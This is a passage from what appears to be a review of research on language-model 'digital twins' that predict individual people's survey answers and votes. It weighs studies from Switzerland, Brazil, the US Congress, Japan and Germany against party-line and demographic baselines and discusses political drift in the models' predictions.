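Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on three groups. The first was 18 Swiss candidates, three from each of six parties, who had answered the questionnaire of a website that matches voters with politicians. The second was six German parties, and the third was 21 Americans, three for each point on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The Swiss candidates answered yes or no, while the German parties and the Americans could also be neutral.

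The main measure was macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the person's answers of that kind it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the possible answers, so a model that always says yes scores badly. These are the results for the largest of the three base models, which did best overall, with the score for random guessing in brackets:

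| Group | Models trained | Training questions each | Test questions each | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss candidates | 18 | 48 | 12 | 70.7% (50%) | 73.9% (50%) |
| German parties | 6 | 646 to 760 | 30 | 53.2% (33.3%) | 75.1% (33.3%) |
| US respondents | 21 | 67 | 12 | 45.4% (33.3%) | 62.3% (33.3%) |

All of these scores beat random guessing, but that is an easy test. The published answer counts imply that one could get about 61% of the German test questions right by giving each party its most common training answer every time. The trained models' accuracy of 75% is 14 points better than this, compared with 42 points better than guessing. (Berdoz and colleagues list an accuracy of 27% for this rule, but that is identical to its macro-F1 score and looks like a copying error.)

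For the Swiss candidates, training was only slightly more accurate than prompting. When Berdoz and colleagues prompted the same base model with a candidate's answers on the topic in question (about four on average), it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% after training. The test covered only 216 answers, so this gap could easily be due to chance. Training helped much more with the German parties and the US respondents, where prompting reached only 45% and 42%.

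The US respondents were the only ordinary voters in the study, and the models did worst on them. Politicians and parties have reasons to keep their answers consistent, while many voters do not hold stable views on most issues. The models also rarely predicted neutral answers correctly, and they did worse for people who gave them often. In training, the neutral label covered doubt, indifference and middling views alike, and it depended partly on how Berdoz and colleagues simplified the survey. Someone who answered that women who demand equality seek special favours "about half the time" counted as neutral under their main scheme and as a yes under an alternative one. The choice of scheme therefore changed both the scores and the opinions that the models were learning.

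### Which way the Swiss agents erred

To see whether the errors had a political direction, Berdoz and colleagues used all the candidates' answers from the 2023 Swiss election to draw a map with left–right and conservative–liberal axes. They placed each of the 18 candidates on it twice, first using the candidate's own answers to the test questions and then the trained agent's.

On average, the agents were more conservative than the candidates. Agents for left-wing and centrist candidates also moved right, while agents for right-wing candidates moved left, so the group drifted towards the centre-right. The map probably understates how far the agents would drift if they answered every question, because it uses their answers to only the 12 test questions and the candidates' real answers to the rest.

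Some of this shift to the right would happen even without political bias. If a candidate gives the left-wing answer to almost every question, nearly any mistake will make the agent look more right-wing. That explanation works less well for the centrists, whose agents could have moved either way. The shift is surprising because earlier studies mostly found that language models lean left and libertarian. Correcting these agents for the usual left-wing lean would have made many of them worse.

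The agents were also less accurate for right-wing and centrist candidates than for left-wing ones. Berdoz and colleagues tested whether the base model's own politics caused this by reversing every answer, which made right-wing candidates' answers left-wing. The agents for these candidates became more accurate, but not as accurate as those for the real left-wing candidates. This suggests that the model's politics matter, but that left-wing candidates' answers may also be easier to predict from one another.

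In another test, Berdoz and colleagues changed only the invented arguments from the first stage of training, not the candidates' recorded answers. When all the arguments had a progressive slant, agents for right-wing candidates became much less accurate, and agents for left-wing candidates did not consistently improve. A conservative slant mainly made agents for left-wing candidates less accurate. Text that no candidate had written was therefore enough to change how well the agents represented them. The conservative and original arguments shifted the agents in similar ways, which suggests that the original drift came mostly from the base model.

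### Training on many people's answers

Training a separate model for everyone is expensive, and few people have answered enough questions to make it work well. With only a few dozen examples, a model can memorise the answers without learning what connects them. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, therefore train one model on everyone's survey answers first and then add a small correction for each person. In simplified form, the weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) become:

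W = W₀ + U(Σ + C)Vᵀ

Here W₀ is the original model, and the shared training produces U, Σ and V. U and V roughly identify a small number of directions in which changing the model changes its survey answers, and Σ sets the strength of each change. Only C differs from person to person. It starts at zero and adjusts or mixes the shared directions to fit that person's answers. With eight directions, C contains 64 numbers for each set of weights, so 20 to 40 answers can be enough to train it. The full method adds another small personal term for quirks that the shared directions miss.

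A person with no recorded answers would get the shared model, and someone with a few would get a slightly adjusted version of it, so the method draws on other people's answers by design. In tests on four Pew surveys and the General Social Survey, using one of the base models, the best version with personal corrections was 0.6 to 6 points more accurate than the best model without them. But with another base model, a version without personal corrections did better on the General Social Survey, by 56% to 46%. GPT-5, a much larger model, reached 51% on that survey when its prompt contained five relevant past answers from the person, so personal training does not reliably beat a stronger model given a few well-chosen facts.

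Park and colleagues trained a model on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. It predicted new participants' answers somewhat better than their prompted twins did. This works for a standard survey question that thousands of people have already answered, but a new bill has no such record, so a twin voting on it would have to rely on patterns from older questions. Larger training sets might make those patterns more general. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model that Kolluri and colleagues trained on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, although they mainly tested how well it predicted the responses of groups.

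All of these methods learn from the options people chose. Jarrett and colleagues instead trained their stand-ins on opinions and criticisms that people in the UK had written in consensus exercises. The questions came from a pool of 5,645 about divisive political issues. Training made the model more likely to produce the words the participants had used. Writing takes participants more effort than ticking boxes, but it gives the model some of their own arguments to learn from.

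### Descriptions written by a model

A builder who has only a few facts about someone may use a language model to fill in the rest. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects simulated opinions. They started with combinations of age, sex, race and state drawn from US census data. Models then added details such as income and occupation, then more subjective ones such as political views and personal habits. In the most elaborate version, a model wrote a free-form life story. One such story turned a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas into Elena Moreno, who grew up speaking Spanish at home and earned a degree in business administration.

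Li, Chen and colleagues produced about a million of these personas with six models and asked them to vote in the last three US presidential elections. In a simulation of the 2024 election, the personas with only census facts came closest to the real results. The more detail the model had invented, the further left the vote moved, until the personas with full life stories gave every state to the Democrats. The same drift appeared in 2016 and 2020, even though the models had probably seen the real results in training. On questions outside elections, personas with more invented detail were also more likely to choose the environmentally friendly car over the cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a summary from the Columbia University lab behind this work, calls the drift a "blue-shift".

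A possible cause is the tone of the life stories, which were more positive and emotional than the plainer descriptions, with many words like "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. Models may also invent an unrepresentative set of people to begin with. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), model-generated populations consisted mostly of young, educated people from rich Western countries, and giving them extremely neurotic personalities made more of them progressive.

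None of these personas represented a real person, so the experiments show errors about populations, not how often a model would misrepresent a particular person. But the same kind of error can occur when a builder has a model add details to a thin profile of the nurse. If she says she grew up on a farm, that is evidence about her, because it distinguishes her from many people who otherwise resemble her. If a model invents the farm from her age and state, the detail adds no information about her. If F is the facts, D is the description the model invents from them, and V is her real view, then P(V | F, D) = P(V | F), so the description should not change the estimate of her view.

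If a language model writes a description of a person and then treats it as true, it is using its own guesses as evidence, and its estimate of that person's views will change. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people with certain census facts will vote Democratic. Working from those facts alone, it could give 60 out of 100 such personas a Democratic vote. If it first writes a life story for each persona and makes every story fit the likelier party, all 100 may vote Democratic.

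A person's own account of her views can be wrong or flattering, but the mistakes are her own and may reveal something about how she sees herself. A summary written by a model can mix what she said with what the model inferred. From "I usually vote in every election", a model might record that she votes regularly, or that she has a strong sense of civic duty. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* treats how much the model may infer at this step as the designer's choice. Unless the profile marks which lines are inferences, the digital twin will treat her sense of civic duty as something she said.

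## What predicting a person's votes can and cannot show

In an augmented democracy, digital twins would vote on their owners' behalf, so the obvious test is to compare a twin's votes with its owner's. The percentage of matches means little by itself, because many votes are easy to predict. If a woman sides with her party on nine bills in ten, anyone who knows the party's position on each bill can predict her vote 90% of the time.

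Researchers therefore need a *baseline*, a simple rule whose score the twin has to beat. For votes, the most important is the *party-line baseline*, which predicts that a person always sides with the party or candidate nearest their stated ideology. A *demographic baseline* also uses facts such as age, sex and education. A third rule ignores the person and predicts whichever option is most popular. If a twin does no better than these rules, its score is not evidence that it captures anything particular to its owner.

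### Choosing between policies in Brazil

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tests Hidalgo's proposal on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on a website called Brazucracia saw two policy proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred. The 67 proposals came mainly from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on the left, and Jair Bolsonaro, on the right. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people, an average of about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs.

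Gudiño and colleagues randomly split the participants in half, trained six language models on the choices of one half, and tested them on the choices of the other. The most accurate model, Llama 2, picked the same proposal as the participant 76.7% of the time. GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon scored about 70%, and guessing would have scored 50%. These models are long out of date, so the design of the test now matters more than the exact scores.

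Because the two halves contained different people, the models had seen none of the test participants' choices. The prompt described each participant by sex, age group, ideology, education, city, state, and urban or rural residence. In one example, the model had to imagine being a young, left-wing, college-educated man in urban Rio de Janeiro. Everyone who fitted that description would get the same predictions. The main test therefore measured how well a model predicts the choices of a type of person, although Gudiño-Rosero, whose thesis reprints the study, presents it as research on personalised digital twins.

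In another part of the study, the model saw some of a participant's choices before predicting others, which is closer to what a twin would have to do. But Gudiño and colleagues report only how well those predictions recovered the whole group's ranking of the proposals, not how often they matched the participant's own choices.

The party-line baseline in this study, which Gudiño and colleagues call the *bundle rule*, predicts that left-wing participants choose Lula's proposals and conservatives choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants compared a proposal from Lula's programme with one from outside it, the rule predicted their choice correctly 71% of the time. All six models were right at least 80% of the time, and Llama 2 beat the rule by 15 points. Across both ideologies and both programmes, the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals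 come from the same programme, but the models predicted 65% to 77% of those choices correctly.

The models had picked up something that party allegiance misses, but it may not have been anything about individuals, because some proposals are more popular than others. If most participants preferred action against illegal mining to higher fertiliser production, two policies that appeared in both programmes, a model could learn this from the training half and predict it for everyone in the test half. Popularity carried over between groups. When Gudiño and colleagues compared two non-overlapping random samples of 53 participants, a proposal's success in one sample explained 72% of the variation in its success in the other. Changing which demographic facts went into the prompt also made little difference to the estimates of the group's preferences. Gudiño and colleagues did not report how well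 a rule that always picks the more popular proposal would do, so it is unclear how much of the 77% depended on knowing anything about the participant.

It is also unclear how close 77% is to the best possible score. Gudiño and colleagues report a test–retest figure of 95%, but it measures how stable the whole group's ranking is across samples of participants. They do not report how consistently individuals answer when asked the same questions again.

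All six models did better at predicting left-wing participants than centrists or conservatives, and better at predicting college-educated participants than others. Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so the sample's leftward lean does not explain the gap. The models may have learned more about the opinions of left-wing and educated people from their original training data, or left-wing participants may have agreed with one another more.

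The choices of four of the six models, including Llama 2, also depended on the order of the options. When the two proposals swapped places, these models chose the same proposal less than 70% of the time. A participant would have good reason to object to an agent whose vote depended on which proposal came first.

### Twins of members of Congress

Members of the US Congress leave far more evidence of their views than the Brazilian volunteers did, and they vote in public. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, used a database of more than 3 million posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 1,171 current and former members. Each member's twin used the same small model, Llama 3 8B. For each question, the prompt named the member and included their most relevant past post.

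Some of the twins wrote posts that closely resembled the member's own. For 16 of the 100 members Helm and colleagues sampled, a statistical classifier was no better at distinguishing the twin's posts from the member's than at distinguishing two batches of the member's own posts.

Helm and colleagues predicted votes on 13 House bills without asking the twins how they would vote. For each bill, they had ChatGPT write 20 questions, and each twin answered every question 20 times in the form of a post. Another model turned the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Helm and colleagues used these numbers to place twins with similar answers close together on a map. They then predicted each member's vote from the real votes of the members whose twins were nearest. If the twins nearest a Republican's twin belonged to members who had mostly voted yes, the prediction was yes.

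| Way of predicting a House member's vote | Median accuracy over 13 bills |
|---|---|
| How most of the member's party voted | 88% |
| How members with similar twins voted | 87% |
| How members with similar real posts voted | 62% |
| How most members voted | 62% |

The twins' answers evidently contained a lot of information about votes, since predictions from the real posts used in the prompts were no better than the majority rule. Much of that information may have been about party. A language model can often tell a politician's party from their name, and a map that only separated Democrats from Republicans would predict votes about as well as the party line. Helm and colleagues also gave their method a slight advantage by choosing the most accurate number of neighbours for each bill. It still did not beat the party-line baseline overall, although it did better on bills where many members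 voted against their party.

The method can predict a person's vote only after other people have voted on the same bill. Helm and colleagues suggest using it when a bill has passed the House and is waiting for the Senate. They give each senator a *flip score*, which is higher the closer the senator's twin is to the twin of a House member from the same party who voted against the party on that bill. According to the line they fitted to results from four bills, about 10% of senators with the lowest score crossed party lines, compared with about 32% of those with the highest. Four bills are not many, but this result is better evidence than the 87% figure that the twins captured differences between members of the same party, because the party-line baseline treats all of a party's senators alike and so cannot predict such a difference.

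### Two agents that are both 85% accurate

An agent can match the party-line baseline with or without copying the party. Suppose a voter agrees with her party on 85 bills out of 100. Agent A copies the party every time, so it predicts 85 of her votes correctly. Agent B works from her own views but makes 15 mistakes, which gives it the same score.

| | Right when she agrees with the party (85 bills) | Right when she disagrees (15 bills) | Total |
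|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Agent B | 76 | 9 | 85 |

Agent B votes against the party on 18 bills. The voter would have done the same on nine of these and stayed with the party on the other nine. If B had picked 18 bills at random, it would have found about three of her 15 disagreements with the party, so it must have learned something about her beyond her party affiliation. The total doesn't show this because the nine mistakes cancel the nine successes.

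When the choice is yes or no, an agent beats the baseline of always predicting the party line only if more than half of its departures from that line are right, since each departure gains a point if right and loses one if wrong. This is difficult when the agent's owner rarely disagrees with her party. An agent could fail to beat the baseline even if it has a good deal of accurate information about her.

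The two agents are equally accurate overall, and one more mistake by B would put A ahead. The voter might well prefer B, since she would hardly need an agent trained on her views if she were happy to follow her party on everything. But B also casts nine votes against her party that she would not have cast, and she might mind those more than the disagreements A misses. To compare these errors, she needs to see separate results for the bills where she agrees with her party (100% for A and 89% for B) and the bills where she disagrees (0% for A and 60% for B).

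Published accuracy figures seldom make this possible. The twins of members of Congress might have reached 87% either way, although their flip scores suggest they resembled agent B at least a little. Ordinary voters are harder to test like this because those with stable views mostly agree with their own party.

### Thirty students and ten shareholder votes

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a 2026 Stanford University class that came closer than the Brazilian study to testing twins of individuals, because each agent worked from what one student had told it. Andrew Hall, a political economist, ran the class with two assistants. They asked 30 undergraduates to vote yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without telling them that their answers would later serve as a test. The following week, the students explained their views to Claude, Anthropic's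 AI model. The class's software inserted each student's explanation into the prompt of that student's agent, which ran on a small version of Claude.

The students approached this in different ways. One began by summarising her views on labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that Claude kept returning to those subjects, so she asked for ten quick questions likely to be really hard for her, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. Another student answered only a handful of questions but told Claude to argue with him. From time to time it summarised what it had inferred about his values, and he responded to the summaries.

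A third student gave only five answers, all long. He explained how to decide on issues of that kind, which evidence to trust and where the rule stopped applying. For example, he wanted the agent to extend his approach to emissions to pollution and deforestation, but to treat investing by environmental and social criteria separately. A fourth let Claude choose the questions, then asked what it had assumed about him. Claude replied that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions. He had never said so, but he thought it was exactly right. The fifth had Claude write a "constitution" of her values from the newsletters she followed, a method that depends on her agreeing with what she reads.

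On average, the agents gave the same answer as their students on 62% of the votes. The agents for the student who asked for hard questions and the student who wanted a debate matched them on all ten votes.

Hall, Fleming and Mayhew compare the average score of 62% with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. They do not give the score for copying the class's most popular answer to each proposal. If students typically split 62 to 38, an agent that did this would also have scored 62%, without using any information about the student it represented.

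They also argue that the two perfect scores are very unlikely to be luck, putting the odds at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had been flipping coins. The correct figure for 30 agents is about 1 in 2,450, and theirs would fit a class of 22. Both figures rule out coin-flipping for practical purposes, but nobody needs to suppose that the agents were flipping coins. They were right 62% of the time. If every agent had that same chance on every vote, its probability of getting all ten right would be

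q = 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.0084

or about 1 in 119. The probability that at least two of the 30 agents would do so is

1 − (1 − q)³⁰ − 30q(1 − q)²⁹ ≈ 0.026

which means about once in 38 trials. This is still fairly unlikely, so some agents were probably better than others. They need not have been much better. If half of them were right 72% of the time and the other half 52%, the average would still be 62%, but two or more perfect scores would turn up about once in nine trials. (All of these figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, which is only roughly true when everyone votes on the same ten proposals.)

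The better agents may have had better instructions or students who were easier to predict. Almost any method will produce a good agent for someone who takes the same side on every question about corporate responsibility. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew think that hard questions and debate are probably a good approach, but they want repeated tests first. That caution is sensible, since they describe only one student for each method and ten votes are too few to rule out chance.

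Debate can also change a student's views, which this test would miss. Members of the class were unsure what they thought on many issues, and at times they felt that they were letting Claude do the thinking. If a conversation changed a student's mind, the agent would learn the new view and score lower for it, because the students had cast their test votes before the conversations. Perfect scores on separate votes also don't show that an agent can bargain for its owner, as the class found when it put the same agents into a simulated legislature.

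### What a vote leaves open

People with different positions can cast the same votes, partly because a single option can combine several policies. A proposal from Bolsonaro's programme in Brazil combined giving people legal title to land with strengthening the institutions that guarantee access to firearms. Somebody who picked it might have wanted the land titles, the firearms policy or both, and a model trained on that choice could not infer which.

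A choice between two proposals is also ambiguous. Two participants on the website might both choose action against tax evasion over more privatisation, one because he opposes privatisation and the other because he thinks tax evasion is more urgent, though he favours both. They would vote in opposite ways on a bill that dealt only with privatisation.

Votes can also be tactical. Gudiño-Rosero points out that recorded votes in a parliament may reflect party discipline, or the choice of what to put to a vote, rather than what members think. Helm and colleagues suggest that this may have been true of some votes on the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, a pandemic relief bill on which their method predicted votes less accurately than assuming members followed the party line. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, so Republican opposition could not stop the bill. A Republican who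 liked it could vote no to show party loyalty and still enjoy the benefits at home. Helm and colleagues have no direct evidence that anyone did this. If some members did, a twin that predicted a yes vote would have been wrong about the vote even though it correctly represented the member's view of the policy.

People also vote the same way for different reasons. Three residents might vote against a nuclear power station, one because she fears an accident, one because of the price and one because it would be built near his house. Their votes on that proposal would be identical, but a lower price would win over the second resident and a different site would win over the third.

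More votes can narrow down a resident's possible reasons. If she opposed the first power station but supports a cheaper one, then price probably mattered to her. Enough votes on enough variations would rule out many wrong accounts of her position. But real votes seldom provide these variations, because politicians don't write bills to isolate one voter's reasons. The twin's builder would usually have to ask her about hypothetical cases.

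### From a person's views to a party

Conversely, an agent might know a person's views but still choose the wrong party in an election because it incorrectly infers the vote from those views.

In the last week before Japan's Lower House election of 8 February 2026, Miyazaki and Andrew Hall asked five AI models to recommend one of eleven parties. Their paper, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026), covers 36,300 requests made on behalf of invented voters, who differed in sex, region and whether they lived in a city. Most requests also gave the voter's opinion on a single issue, such as whether to amend Japan's pacifist constitution.

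When the models were not told a voter's opinion, they seldom recommended the Japanese Communist Party. Three of them tended to recommend the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and the other two usually declined to choose. On most of the issues, a left-wing opinion made the models much more likely to recommend the Communists. For voters who opposed amending the constitution, the share of Communist recommendations rose by between 37 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

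The Communists opposed an amendment, but so did the Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a smaller left-wing party. On every issue where the Communists took the left-wing side, at least one other party held the same position. The models were therefore choosing between parties that fitted the voter's stated opinion equally well, and they kept choosing the Communists. An agent that voted like this for thousands of left-wing people would shift votes from one left-wing party to another without getting anyone's opinion wrong.

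The models sometimes recommended a party that did not share the voter's opinion. When a newspaper asked the parties whether Japan should strengthen relations with China, the Communists answered "neither", while the Social Democrats and one other party agreed. But when a voter wanted cooperation with China, Communist recommendations rose by 60 points for GPT-5 Mini and 42 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 Mini made a similar mistake in favour of the LDP, shifting 72 points towards it when a voter wanted to admit more foreign workers. The LDP had also answered "neither" on that question, while three other parties, including the Communists, leaned in favour. The recommendations may have reflected something other than the parties' answers to the newspaper, such as their records in office.

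Miyazaki and Hall trace the preference for the Communists to the sources the models could access. The party's website, which includes its daily newspaper, is open to everyone, while major Japanese newspapers block AI companies from collecting their articles. The party's site was among those the models cited most. But the pattern largely persisted when Miyazaki and Hall switched off web search. In tests on newer models that March, left-wing opinions raised Communist recommendations by 56 points for GPT-5.4 with search and 60 without, and by 43 and 42 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The effect shrank considerably without search for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Access to sources during search may therefore explain part of the pattern, but several models had apparently learned the association in training.

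Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, who separates the problem of which sources the models read from the problem of how they should turn a voter's values into advice. Better sources would not solve the second problem. If a voter has given only one opinion and three parties share it, an agent does not have enough information to choose a party and could reasonably ask for more.

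Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested the same step on real people who had given somewhat more information. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Respondents had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and public spending, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave these numbers to Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for. They compared its advice with the party that scored highest on a simple formula:

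score = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢ|

For each issue i, xᵢ is the voter's position, zᵢ is the party's position according to political scientists, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. A score of zero means complete agreement. Suppose a voter rates the importance of immigration at 5 and of climate policy at 1. One party is 3 points away from her on immigration and agrees with her on climate, so it scores −15. A second party is 1 point away on immigration and 5 points away on climate, so it scores −10 and is the better match. If she cared equally about both issues, the first party would be the better match, so an agent given her opinions but not her priorities could easily choose the wrong party.

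Gemini had both, and it agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. When they differed, it usually picked another party on the same side of politics. But it recommended the far-right AfD more often than the formula did (to 29% of voters, compared with 19%) and the left-wing party Die Linke less often (to less than 2%, compared with 5%). Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why. If Gemini rated the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the political scientists did, for instance, it would recommend the AfD to more opponents of immigration. The formula is only one reasonable way of matching voters to parties, so some of the disagreements may not be errors. Even so, an agent with an accurate record of its owner's views could repeatedly favour one party over another for reasons unrelated to the owner.

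The same data show that people's votes are only loosely tied to their views. Gemini's recommendation matched the party the person had voted for in just over a third of cases. Atkinson and Saproza were not trying to predict votes, and three issues leave out much of what matters to people, including the candidates and the parties' past conduct. By the formula, Gemini's choice would have matched just over half of the voters better than their own choice did, and about 12% worse. A test of predictive accuracy would count every disagreement as a mistake by the agent. That is fair if the agent's job is to vote as its owner would have, but not if its job is to choose the party closest to the owner's stated views.

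## How well models reproduce the survey answers of particular people

Party predicts how a politician votes well, but it predicts less well whether someone trusts banks, believes in God or worries about race relations. Surveys on such subjects are therefore a better test of whether a digital twin has captured something about a person beyond their party. They also provide a hundred or more answers per person to check.

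The two largest tests seem to disagree. Park and colleagues found that models given a person's interview and survey answers were much more accurate than models given only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues found almost no such advantage, even though they gave their models each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The teams measured success differently, but their results seem to differ mainly because their test questions differed in how closely they resembled the information the models were given.

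### Predicting answers to the General Social Survey

After the two-hour interviews, Park and colleagues had their 1,052 participants answer the core questions of the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. They scored the twins on 150 questions, after dropping 27 that nearly duplicated interview questions. They never gave a twin the person's answer to the question it was predicting, and they counted a prediction as right only if it exactly matched the option the person chose.

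| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | – |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 47% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 47% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 65% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 77% |
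| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy makes the combined twins look nearly perfect, since 72.8/79.5 is about 0.92. But by the same measure the demographic twins score 0.76, although they barely beat the rule of giving everyone the most common answer. Even random guessing scores 0.44. The last column instead shows how much of the distance between the demographic baseline and retest agreement each method covers. For the combined twins, this is

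(72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) ≈ 0.65

Out of 150 questions, a typical demographic twin got about 91 right and a typical combined twin about 109, while people repeated their own answer on about 119. (Retest agreement is not a strict ceiling, because a steady guess can beat a person's own inconsistent repeat.)

The 65% figure is probably slightly too high. Retest agreement compares answers from two different days, but the combined twins used material from the first session to predict answers from that same session. Someone who was in a bad mood that day, or who misunderstood a scale, may have made similar errors in the answers given to the twin and the answers it had to predict. When Park and colleagues scored the twins against the second session instead, the combined twins' accuracy fell to 70.7%, while the demographic twins stayed at 60.3%, so the combined twins closed about 54% of the gap.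 Twins with only survey answers lost more accuracy than twins with only interviews, as one would expect if the survey twins' accuracy came partly from quirks in how people filled in the questionnaire that day.

The trained model in the table is Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. It scored 69.0% before training when given interviews and survey answers, but only 62.2% after training when given demographic facts alone. Learning how Americans in general answer these questions was therefore of little use without detailed information about the person.

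The survey covers people's background, work and religion as well as their opinions. Interviews were most useful on those first three subjects, while survey answers were more useful for predicting attitudes. This is partly because the twins had a person's answers to closely related questions. For example, a twin predicting someone's answer to one question about premarital sex might already have their answer to another.

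Park and colleagues have a commercial stake in the subject. Three of them co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, a fourth owns shares in it, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. They collected the data before either company existed, but revised the study afterwards. They added the combined twins, the trained models and the measures of distortion after publishing their original analysis plan. The less favourable study, which relied on public data, is therefore a useful check, although none of this makes the results wrong.

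### Nineteen new studies with the same people

Peng and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans spent an average of almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. They invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, fake news and hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 took part in at least one. Each person's twin, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. This produced 164 outcomes to compare, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

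Most of these answers were on numerical scales, so Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. So a score of 0.75 on this measure doesn't mean that the twin matched her answer three times out of four, and it can't be compared with 75% on the General Social Survey.

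| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were 0.119 more accurate than random answers, but the model was already 0.105 more accurate with no information about the person. Demographic facts added another 0.012. The person's remaining answers added 0.002, which could easily be chance.

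This measure of accuracy favors cautious guesses. If people's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answers 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average. Its accuracy is therefore 0.75, slightly higher than that of the full twins, even though it predicts the same answer for everyone.

### Matching answers and telling people apart

The correlation in the last column measures how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people. For each question, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and 0 means they show no such tendency.

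Suppose four people answer 3, 3, 5 and 5 on a seven-point scale. If all four twins answer 4, each is off by one point, so their accuracy is 0.83. But because the twins' answers don't vary, Peng and colleagues count the correlation as 0. If the twins instead answer 4, 4, 6 and 6, the accuracy is still 0.83, but the correlation is 1.

The results were similar for a question about feeling a lack of control. Full twins had a correlation of 0.56 with the people they represented, compared with 0.11 for demographic twins, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89. The 500 answers helped the model rank people by how little control they felt, but hardly helped it predict the number each person gave.

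The average correlation of 0.20 is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, the chance that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. This gives about 56% for the full twins and 55% for the demographic ones, when a coin toss would give 50%. Some of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in people's own answers. If noise makes up half the variance, even a twin that knew everyone's true view would have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. That limit is well above what the twins achieved.

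Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, but they calculate their main ones separately for each person, across questions. These correlations measure whether the twin scored high on the same questions as the person. A twin can do well on this measure without any information about the person, because almost everyone gives higher answers to certain questions.

For example, suppose two voters rate their support for three policies from 1 to 7:

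| | Keeping state pensions | A carbon tax | Closing public libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Second voter | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Twin of either voter | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Both twins give the average answer to each question. Each twin's answers correlate at about 0.99 with its voter's across the three questions, because both voters like pensions and dislike closing libraries. But the correlation across the two voters is 0 for every question, because the twins give the same answer.

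Park and colleagues' personality results show how large this effect can be. The demographic twins had an average correlation of 0.73 with the people they represented across five personality traits. Their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the average score for everybody. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues also estimate correlations between the attitudes assumed to lie behind people's answers, such as 0.64 for questions with ordered options. These aren't comparable with Peng and colleagues' 0.20 either, because that figure is based on the raw answers.

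### How twins' answers differ from people's

Both teams also looked for errors that recur across many twins. Park and colleagues measured eight, comparing the people with the demographic twins and the combined ones:

| Distortion | People | Demographic twins | Combined twins | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers off target, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 57% |
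| Distance between distributions, in answer options | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 49% |
| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 60% |
| Variation that falls along a single dimension | 14% | 43% | 24% | 64% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 46% |
| Excess rationality in economic games | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.043 | none |

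Richer information roughly halved seven of the eight distortions but eliminated none. The trained model reduced the typical distortion further, by 69%, but did not fix the excess rationality.

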